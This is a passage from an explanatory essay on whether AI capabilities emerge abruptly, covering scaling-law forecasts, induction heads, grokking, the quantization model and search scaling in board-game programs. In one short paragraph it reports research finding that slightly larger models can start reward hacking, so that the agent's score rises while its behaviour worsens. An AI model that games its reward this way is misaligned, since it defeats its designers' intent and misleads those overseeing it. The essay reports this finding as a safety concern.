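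It can also be hard to find a smooth quantity to track. An addition problem has one correct string of digits, so a developer can track the probability the model gives to each correct digit. But a software bug may have thousands of acceptable fixes, so the probability the model gives to any one of them is a poor guide to whether it will find a fix that works.

### Extrapolating past a bend

An ordinary power law can't describe a score that stays flat and then improves quickly, so it can't forecast one either. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a more flexible formula from astrophysics. It joins several power laws together smoothly:

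y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · … · (1 + (x/dₙ)^(1/fₙ))^(−cₙfₙ)

Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, and x is whatever the developer is increasing, such as the size of the dataset. The level that y approaches as x grows without limit is a, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment when both axes are logarithmic. Each further bracket adds one bend, called a break. For each break, d is its position, c is the change in slope, and f is its width, so a small f means a sharp break. A curve with one break has six constants to fit.

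The width matters a great deal for forecasting. Suppose the error rate starts out flat at 1 and a single break lies at x = 1,000. With a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 2, the formula gives these error rates:

| x | Wide break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.0000 |
| 500 | 0.44 | 0.9998 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

With the wide break, experiments at a tenth of the scale already show a detectable drop in error. With the sharp break, the error at half the scale has fallen by only 0.02 percent, which no realistic experiment could distinguish from noise. Doubling x from 1,000 to 2,000 then cuts the error from 87 to 25 percent.

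Caballero and colleagues found a real case of this in four-digit addition. They trained small transformers on datasets of different sizes and averaged more than a thousand runs at each size to remove the variation between random starting points. The break came at about 415 examples. Their formula did not predict it in advance. The formula extrapolated the later improvement accurately only when the data they fitted it to included some results from datasets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at which the break occurred.

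The formula extrapolates well once it has such data. On a standard set of language tasks, it gave the best extrapolation in 75 percent of cases, and the next best formula did so in 10 percent. On image classification, the figures were 69 and 14 percent. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough breaks, their formula could fit almost any smooth curve. A close fit therefore proves little by itself, and they were right to judge the formula on points they had held back from the fitting.

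### Separating easy questions from hard ones

Wu and Lo looked for signs of change inside the flat stretch. They divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, measured by how badly the models below the threshold did on each question. They scored the answers with a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability a model gives the correct option relative to all the other options combined.

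The groups behaved very differently. As models grew, performance on the easiest questions improved, then got worse, then improved steadily. Performance on the hardest questions got worse before it got better. An invented example shows how these movements can cancel out:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Third | 40 | 20 | 30 |
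| Largest | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Somebody who saw only the averages would think that nothing had changed before the largest model.

One of Wu and Lo's hard questions suggests why larger models can do worse for a while. The question is where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". The smaller models gave it an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the option that would have been right without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but still overlooks the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses.

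Wu and Lo turned this observation into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It divides the questions into three groups, fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, extends both curves to larger models, and averages them. It then converts the result into ordinary accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, it predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve did.

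Wu and Lo fitted their curves only to models below the threshold, which is a more demanding test than including a few models above it. But they had found the threshold by looking at the full accuracy curve, including models that had already passed it. A forecaster in real time wouldn't know whether the latest model was just short of the threshold or a thousandfold away. They also used a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions, choosing that degree because they already expected performance to rise, fall and rise again. Polynomials can go badly wrong outside the range of the data, as the approximation to the sine function did earlier. The finding about easy and hard questions is therefore more convincing than the forecasts built on it. It shows that a flat average isn't good evidence of a lack of progress.

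### Fine-tuning small models to see ahead

Snell and colleagues tried to predict, as a forecaster must, when larger models will beat chance on a task where all existing models score no better than chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to improve at a higher loss than an untuned one, so the ability becomes visible in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples moves this point to an even higher loss.

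They describe performance on a task as flat down to a turning point E and rising in a straight line after it:

performance = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score for guessing and A is the slope of the rise. The turning point depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on datasets of several sizes, often including some with only a few hundred examples, and fits k, α and C to the results. They then extrapolate the fit down to the handful of examples an ordinary prompt can hold. This estimates the loss at which larger models will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

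Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the curves to versions with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast turning point was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They then removed the stronger of the small models to see how early they could still forecast the turning point accurately. On MMLU, they could do so with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model had needed. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

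This is the best evidence here that researchers can forecast an emergent ability before any model shows it, but the forecasts don't reach far ahead. On Word in Context, PaLM's largest version used about ten times the compute of the next largest, so a forecast that extended only to four times the compute of existing models might have missed the change. Snell and colleagues compare their results with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered a thousandfold increase in compute, but on a task where smaller models had already begun to succeed.

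They also made one forecast that they couldn't check. On APPS, a difficult programming test, even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. Using fine-tuned versions of the LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The loss at that point would be only about 0.15 lower than the 70-billion model's. An error of 0.1 in the loss, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, could therefore mean a large error in predicted model size for the largest models in this family.

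The method also needs training examples for the task. Such examples exist for many skills, but an open-ended ability such as running a long software project may require a model to combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning will be less informative there. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the turning point. It might bring forward a change that would have happened anyway, or bring out an ability that the weaker model already had.

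### How often forecasts fail

The methods above deal with tasks that researchers chose because they were known to be hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common this difficulty is. They re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier project had tested language models, and found that for 18 of them (39 percent), performance was a simple function of the loss.

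On some of the other 28 tasks, performance improved suddenly. On the rest, it got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, showed no trend, or was too noisy to read. So the 61 percent measures how often a simple forecast fails, and the share of tasks with sudden jumps is smaller.

Lourie and colleagues also compared the project with a second one that used some of the same tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, and the two projects differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one project found no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. Lourie and colleagues conclude that a developer has to check for a predictable trend in each new setting. Their analysis rests on two projects that may share biases, and they acknowledge that better methods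 could make forecasts more reliable.

A later paper, *Small-Scale Experiments* by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), suggests one such improvement. They studied hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that engineers choose before training starts. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

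They traced this to the small models' sensitivity. At 4 million parameters, about 8 percent of the combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Hasty tuning will therefore make small models look worse than they need to, while a large model trained in the same way will come closer to its best. This could create an apparent jump without any change in what larger networks can learn, and careful tuning would remove it. But Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small errors accumulate when researchers extrapolate the loss, and they note that a better choice of metric reduces but doesn't eliminate the irregularities in test scores.

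The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, accepts that particular abilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. It says that researchers can't yet tell whether the new methods will make emergence easier to forecast, and that they disagree about how unpredictable it is. That seems a fair judgement of forecasts for tasks that already have a test. Abilities without a test are harder to forecast, because each method described here starts from a set of questions written for the ability in question. Wei and colleagues noted that developers don't explicitly train models on the tasks where abilities emerge, and that people probably don't know the full range of what a language model can do from a prompt.

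## How single skills are learned abruptly during training

Most of the evidence for emergent abilities comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. Researchers can also test saved copies of a single network from different points in its training, which shows in more detail how it learns a skill. Networks that do no search often learn a skill abruptly, after a long period without visible progress. This counts against the claim that an amortized agent's abilities improve gradually with training.

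### Induction heads

The best-known case of abrupt learning in language models involves induction heads, which continue repeated text. An induction head is a type of attention head, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens each token draws information from. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. A head in an earlier layer has already tagged each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" is tagged with "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the word with that tag and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that were rare in the training data.

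Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much the models gained from context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of the run. The final figure was about the same for small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models also got worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", where they now wrongly expected "Dursley" after "Mrs".

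An induction head needs two layers of attention, and models with only one layer showed no burst. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed the burst too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small finished models took away much of their ability to use context. For the largest models, the researchers did not remove heads and had only about 15 saved copies per run, so the evidence there is only that the heads and the burst appeared at about the same time. Olsson and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which is that the models were learning in this window to combine layers in general, making many mechanisms possible, including induction heads.

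The window covers only 1 or 2 percent of a large model's training, so the change is abrupt relative to the full training run. But 2.5 billion tokens is a lot of text, so this case doesn't refute Millidge's narrow claim about jumps from very little data.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length quadruples the time. They used a minimal task and a modified transformer, so the same formula can't be expected to predict when induction heads emerge in a full language model.

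### Grokking

An induction head appears together with a sudden fall in the training loss. In grokking, performance on examples outside the training set improves suddenly after the training loss has already fallen almost to zero, so an engineer who monitored only the training loss would miss the improvement.

Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the effect in a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters (*Grokking*, 2022). They trained it on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network answered its training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the other half until 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to solve nearly all of them.

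Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs, and found that it had learned to add by rotating around a circle. On an ordinary clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. To add 5 hours to 10 o'clock, turn 300 degrees and then 150 more, which ends at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions. It gives every candidate answer c a score of

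cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the numbers to add and w sets the size of the turn. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Wrong answers close to the right one score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from five different values of w, and only the right answer scores highest on all five.

With the method known, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier copies of the network and measure how much of it was already there. They calculated the loss when they kept only the five useful waves in the output, and again when they removed only those five. Training went through three phases:

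| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation method gradually takes over | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100 percent |

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, seems to drive the last two phases, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than the memorized answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not grok. Nanda and colleagues found steady progress towards the rotation method, whereas Millidge had suggested in an earlier post that grokking might be a random walk among solutions that fit the training data equally well.

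This makes grokking less mysterious, but it doesn't yet provide a warning. Nanda and colleagues designed their two measures by studying the finished network, and they say they can't predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, reports that researchers usually work in this order, analysing the completed mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier copies of the network.

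Grokking poses a problem for one of Millidge's premises, that extra compute only gives an amortized agent a closer fit to the solutions in its data. Power and colleagues' network already fitted its data almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, but it learned the general rule only after a thousand times more training on the same 4,656 problems. The rule only filled in the missing entries of the same table, though, so this result doesn't challenge his other premise, that networks don't generalize accurately to problems very far from their data.

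The effect also depends on scarce data. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of all the problems, removing another 1 percent of all the problems lengthened the wait by 40 to 50 percent. Going from 30 to 25 percent would therefore make it five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on new problems stayed closer to accuracy on the training problems. Nanda and colleagues also saw the gap disappear with more data, but training and test loss still fell sharply some way into training, so more data removed the delay without making learning gradual. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

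### One skill in fifty training runs

Researchers usually train a large model once, which leaves open whether a skill would arrive at the same point if they trained it again. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked into this with Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved 154 copies of each model during training. They took models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and, for each size, ten runs that began from different random weights. (The number that fixes the random choices in a run is its seed, and researchers often call the runs themselves seeds.)

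Baherwani and colleagues' main task shows a model a sequence of tokens, then the same sequence without its last token, which the model has to supply. They defined the point of emergence as the first saved copy of the model that ranked the correct token above all others. Some runs of the smaller models never reached this point, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned the skill earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at different and apparently random times.

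The probability of the correct token stayed very low until the skill emerged, then rose sharply from one saved copy of the model to the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, the jump can't be caused by the all-or-nothing scoring that exaggerates some emergent abilities. But for most of training, the saved copies are 1,000 steps (about two billion tokens) apart, so the probability may have risen steeply but continuously between two measurements.

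To test what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues then took the last copy without the skill and the first copy with it, and recorded where each attention head in the later copy attended on the test sequence. They made the heads in the earlier copy attend to the same places, one head at a time, and left its other computations unchanged. Then they changed the 16 heads that had most raised the probability of the correct token, all at once. This brought out the skill in the earlier copy and recovered most of the difference between the two copies. Two of these heads had gone from attending almost evenly to everything to attending to the previous token and the token to be copied, much like the pair of heads that Olsson and colleagues described.

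The earlier copy evidently had most of what it needed for the skill except the right attention patterns. This is good evidence about the cause of the jump, but the test is of little use as a warning. It needs attention patterns from a later copy that already has the skill, and in most cases it makes the skill appear no more than 1,000 steps earlier, out of 143,000.

Three other tasks gave similar results, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two named people a sentence was about to mention. Each test used a single example because the model learned to solve different examples of the same task at slightly different times. The score on a test with hundreds of examples would therefore rise less steeply than the score on one example.

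### Why a plateau ends suddenly

Nobody can write down the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues invented a task for which the correct pattern is known. The model reads 16 random bits (ones and zeros) and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three specific input bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. The three positions for each output bit stay the same throughout training, but the model has to discover them.

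Someone who has found two of the three positions in this task still does no better than chance, because the third bit is as likely to reverse the answer as not. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and accuracy improves only when all three are right.

A one-layer transformer's loss on a task with several output bits repeatedly stayed level for long stretches and then dropped sharply. Baherwani and colleagues separated the loss by output bit and found that each drop came from solving one bit. Just before the one drop they examined closely, two attention heads had settled on the right positions for that bit. Runs with different seeds learned the bits in different orders. When the researchers biased every head towards the correct positions, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. The plateaus therefore came from the time it took to find the right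 inputs, since the calculation itself was easy to learn.

With 32 input bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one input or on all of them. This is probably because there is only one way to choose all 32 positions but about 600 million ways to choose 16. In a second task, every output depended on a few neighbouring positions in the preceding block of tokens. Longer blocks lengthened the plateau, and at 512 tokens per block no model made progress. The same push towards the correct positions cut the plateau to about 100 steps regardless of block length.

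Abrupt learning also occurs in other language models. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on BERT, an early Google model that learned syntax suddenly when particular attention heads began to follow grammatical structure. They also cite a method by Kangaslahti and colleagues for finding breakthroughs hidden in smooth loss curves. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports that a model trained on Shakespeare one character at a time switched abruptly from producing word fragments to producing whole words, with no visible change in the loss. This result adds little evidence because it comes from a single model with 3.6 million parameters.

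### Luck and model size

The runs of small Pythia models that never learned to repeat a sequence suggest that chance alone decides some outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this with far more runs. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

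As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. But the share of runs with at least 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The exception was at three layers, where a cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly. No model with fewer layers learned to handle longer numbers. This skill seems to require a minimum model size, but that minimum is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

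Suppose the chance that a training run learns some skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five successive model sizes. Averaged over many runs, the scaling curve rises by an even 20 points per step, but a laboratory that trains one model per size sees a model that can't do the task followed by a larger one that can. The first success is most likely at the third size, but the chance of that is only 32 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance that it comes at the first size. A developer who knew the average curve perfectly still couldn't say which model would learn the skill first. A failed run is also weak evidence that the next run at the same size will fail.

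Zhao and colleagues checked whether the scoring method had created the clusters. They replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and the two clusters remained.

Training large models hundreds of times is too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers started with trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then resumed training on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of exam questions. At 5 percent, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero because they no longer gave valid multiple-choice answers. At 10 percent, its runs split into two clusters, and above 20 percent, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model reached that level in every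 run at 10 percent. The loss on the training text showed no clusters. The models were recovering a skill they had before the damage, mostly that of answering in the right format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how a model first acquires knowledge.

### How abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

If single skills arrive in bursts, the smooth power law for the average loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network learns a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. Each is either learned or not. The network learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequency of use falls along a power law. In symbols,

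p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

loss(n) ≈ a + B · n^(−α)

where p_k is the share of tokens whose prediction depends on skill number k, n is the number of skills learned so far, a is the loss that remains when the network has learned everything, and B and α are constants.

Suppose the first skill matters for 1/2 of all tokens, the second for 1/6, the third for 1/12, and skill k for 1/(k(k + 1)), which is close to a power law with α = 1. Suppose also that the loss on a token is 3 before the network learns the relevant skill and 1 afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n skills, 1/(n + 1) of tokens still have a loss of 3, so the average loss is 1 + 2/(n + 1).

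| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in the average from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 0.018 |
| 99 | 1.02 | 0.0002 |

When a model learns its hundredth skill, the loss on the tokens that depend on that skill drops abruptly from 3 to 1, just as it did for the first skill. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0002, too little to notice on a graph.

The model also predicts the order in which a network learns skills. If a network needs 100 examples to learn a skill, it will learn the tenth skill after 11,000 tokens, the hundredth after about a million and the thousandth after about 100 million. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a capability if they could estimate how often that capability would help predict the training text. This seems feasible for skills people have already thought of, but much harder for others.

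They built a dataset of 500 puzzles and used it to show that the mechanism can work. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. Simple networks learned each puzzle abruptly, at roughly its own scale of data or network size, but the average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

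The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Loss fell at one model size on some tokens, but at several sizes on most. They think this suggests that most tokens depend on several skills. They concede that it may be simpler to regard learning as smooth underneath, and that some of the sharp falls could be noise, since they had only one run per size. They also grouped tokens by the skill a small model seemed to be using, and found that group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the agreement is encouraging but not a strict test.

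Later theories keep the list of skills but change how a network learns them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law from the structure of the data, and its model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. With α = 1, the quantization model implies that a network takes 100 times as long to learn ten skills as to learn one, while the paper's own "Domino model" implies ten times as long for some widely used training methods. If networks learn many skills at once, single abilities will arrive less abruptly than the quantization model implies.

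### When the steps don't average out

The smooth curve in the quantization model is the sum of many small, independent steps. Michaud and colleagues therefore expect performance to rise sharply on tasks that depend on one skill, or on several that the network learns at about the same time.

A task that requires several skills together can hide progress for longer. Suppose writing a certain kind of program requires skills 20, 50 and 100 from the small case above. The network learns the first after 42,000 tokens and the last after about a million, and until then none of its programs work. Someone who tested only the programs would see no progress for more than nine-tenths of that time.

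The independence of the skills is also an assumption, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some skills may be prerequisites for others. In the small case, suppose skills 10 to 99 all depend on another skill that the network hasn't learned yet. The loss stays at 1.20 until the network learns that skill. If the 90 skills then follow quickly, the loss drops to 1.02, a fall ten times as large as the one from the tenth skill alone. Baherwani and colleagues' puzzle is a tiny example of this, since the model could do the calculation almost immediately once its attention was in the right place.

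Induction heads may be a real case, if Olsson and colleagues' suggestion about combining layers is right. Their formation produced a visible bump in the average loss, whereas Olsson and colleagues expect learning arithmetic to have a microscopic effect on it. They found only one such bump during training, so skills that greatly improve performance across most kinds of text at once were rare, at least in those models.

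### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

A language model in ordinary training gets a correction on every token, but an agent in reinforcement learning may get only a single reward at the end of a long task, which is another reason for plateaus. Suppose the agent must take ten correct actions in a row. As with exact-match scores on ten-token answers, it very rarely succeeds while it gets each action right only half the time, so it has almost nothing to learn from. At 80 percent per action, it succeeds about a hundred times as often, so it improves faster, which brings still more successes. Exact-match scoring only distorts the measurement of a language model's progress, but the agent's all-or-nothing reward is part of its training and makes the learning itself speed up.

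AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined its network at different stages of training to see when and where it came to represent human chess concepts. According to Nanda and colleagues' summary of the results, the network quickly learned many of these concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. Learning so many concepts in one stretch looks like a burst, though 20,000 steps leave plenty of room for intermediate stages. AlphaZero is a hybrid whose network learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves, so we can't infer from it how fast a purely amortized agent would have learned the same concepts.

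Nanda and colleagues also cite a result about model size rather than training time. Pan and colleagues found that as little as 30 percent more parameters could be enough to produce reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend. This jump is more troubling for safety than suddenly learning chess openings, because the agent's score goes up while its behaviour gets worse.

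### The size of the models

Most of these results come from very small networks. Power and colleagues studied a network with about 400,000 parameters, and Nanda and colleagues studied one with a single layer. Baherwani and colleagues studied models with up to 410 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues went up to 1.5 billion. The largest version of PaLM had 540 billion.

Bigger models learned the same skills earlier and more reliably, so a frontier model presumably learns simple copying near the start of its training. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire sophisticated capabilities in the same way. If they do, Zhao and colleagues' clusters suggest that the least predictable skills would be those that a model of a given size is only just able to learn. In a frontier model, those are the skills that no earlier model had.

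## What more search buys a direct optimizer

Amortized agents learn some skills abruptly, so they improve less smoothly than Millidge's argument assumes. His comparison could still hold if direct optimizers improve even less smoothly, with some increases in search bringing much larger gains than earlier increases of the same size. Board games are a good way to test this because a developer can set the amount of search exactly and count the wins.

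### The cost of looking further ahead

The possible continuations of a game form a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move as a branch to a new position. A tree search follows the branches to some depth and scores the positions there. It then works backwards, assuming each player will choose the move that is best for them. The strongest chess programs combined sophisticated search with scoring rules that human experts had refined over several decades, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

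If every position has b legal moves, looking d turns ahead means examining about b^d positions, where a turn is one move by one player. Each further turn multiplies the work by b, so multiplying the compute by k buys

extra turns = log k / log b

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) says a chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average. With 35 moves per position (b = 35), a slightly less favourable assumption for search, looking five turns ahead means examining about 52 million positions. Ten times the compute adds only 0.65 of a turn.

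Programs do better than this by pruning. Suppose a program has found that one move leads to at least a draw. It then considers a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins the program's queen. It can ignore all the other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse than the first. If the program always examined the best moves first, the work would grow roughly as b^(d/2). Ten times the compute would then let it search about 1.3 turns deeper, and a million times the compute would let it search fewer than eight turns deeper.

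Other programs follow promising lines further than the rest. When one such Go program's thinking time rose from 0.2 to 2 seconds, the average depth of its search trees rose by a factor of 1.24 on a 7×7 board, 1.27 on 13×13 and 1.61 on 15×15 (*Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (2025)). A rival method's trees deepened less, and in some cases became shallower, apparently because it spent the extra time on alternatives near the root.

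### One position and many

Even when search depth grows slowly, a program's evaluation of a particular move can change suddenly. Suppose a player can win by giving up a rook now and forcing checkmate eleven turns later. A program that searches ten turns ahead finds only the loss of the rook and rejects the move. When it searches one turn further, it finds the checkmate, and its evaluation of the move changes from losing to winning.

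In a hypothetical test of 1,000 positions, the decisive turn is between 1 and 20 turns away, with 50 positions at each distance. Each extra turn of lookahead lets the program solve another 50. With ideal pruning, ten times the compute raises its score by about 6.5 percentage points, whether it previously searched five turns ahead or fifteen. The program goes abruptly from failing to solving each position, but its average score rises steadily, just as many abruptly learned skills can add up to a smooth loss curve.

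How smoothly the score rises depends on how the distances vary. If 800 of the 1,000 positions had their decisive turn at a distance of twelve, the score would jump when the search reached that depth. The nine-room maze, with its single route to the exit, is an extreme case.

Searching without any clues also produces a steep curve. Suppose a program is trying to open a lock with a million possible codes, and a wrong code gives no hint of how close it was. The chance of success is 0.1 percent after a thousand tries, 1 percent after ten thousand, 10 percent after a hundred thousand and 100 percent after a million. The chance rises in proportion to the compute, but someone who had seen the first two tenfold increases add about 10 percentage points in total would not expect the third to add 90. Chess is different because a program can usually score a position long before the game ends, so it can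 use partial progress to guide its search.

### How AlphaZero combines a network with search

AlphaZero builds its search tree through repeated simulations rather than by examining every branch to a fixed depth. Each simulation follows a path from the root to a position not yet in the tree. A neural network then outputs a probability for each legal move from that position (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). The program uses the value to update the average for each move along the path. After the last simulation, it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

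During a simulation, the program chooses the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after that move, P(a) is the probability the network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours moves that the network gives a high probability but the program has seldom tried.

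Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and that c is 1.5. After 16 visits, the program has tried A 12 times with an average value of −0.1, and B 4 times with an average of 0.2. The formula gives A a score of about 0.22 and B 0.56, so the next simulation tries B. If this pattern continues, B will overtake A in visits, and search will have corrected the network's initial preference for A.

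The network can also keep the search from trying a good move. If it gives move A a probability of 0.99 and move B 0.01, and the two have equal values so far, the program won't try B until it has tried A about a hundred times. A search of 50 simulations would therefore miss a win that starts with B. So a hybrid's ability to depart from its past behaviour depends partly on what its network has learned.

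Training turns the results of search into a better network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the process for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor:

1. The program starts with random weights and plays against itself, using search to choose every move.
2. For each position, it records how the search divided its simulations among the moves, and who eventually won.
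3. Training adjusts the network so that its policy matches the search's choices and its value matches the winner.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The network learns to produce in one pass what previously took many simulations, and the next search uses the improved network. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. Its overall performance improved smoothly, but it was late to learn "ladders", capturing sequences that can cross the whole board and that human beginners learn early.

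### What an Elo rating measures

The studies of these programs measure playing strength in Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score when they meet:

expected score of player 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, and one rated 400 points above should score 91 percent. Only rating differences matter, so players with the same rating in two separate groups can differ in strength.

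Elo is a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, define a player's underlying strength γ by r = 400 log₁₀ γ, where r is the Elo rating. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of Elo points, s, then γ grows as a power law in compute with exponent s/400. Power laws also describe a language model's loss.

### An explicit search for spikes

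One aim of *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) was to find out whether performance would show "spikes" as compute or the game's difficulty increased. A spike as compute increased might mean that a model had reached some key insight.

The game was Hex, which has simple rules and a board of adjustable size. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the networks' depth and width and the length of training. He saved 2,800 copies during training and rated them by having each pair play 1,024 games. Every player searched a tree of 64 nodes per move. The top of the rating scale was zero, the rating of a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

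For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any model had reached with a given amount of training compute. Each curve was flat at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Performance changed smoothly with both compute and board size.

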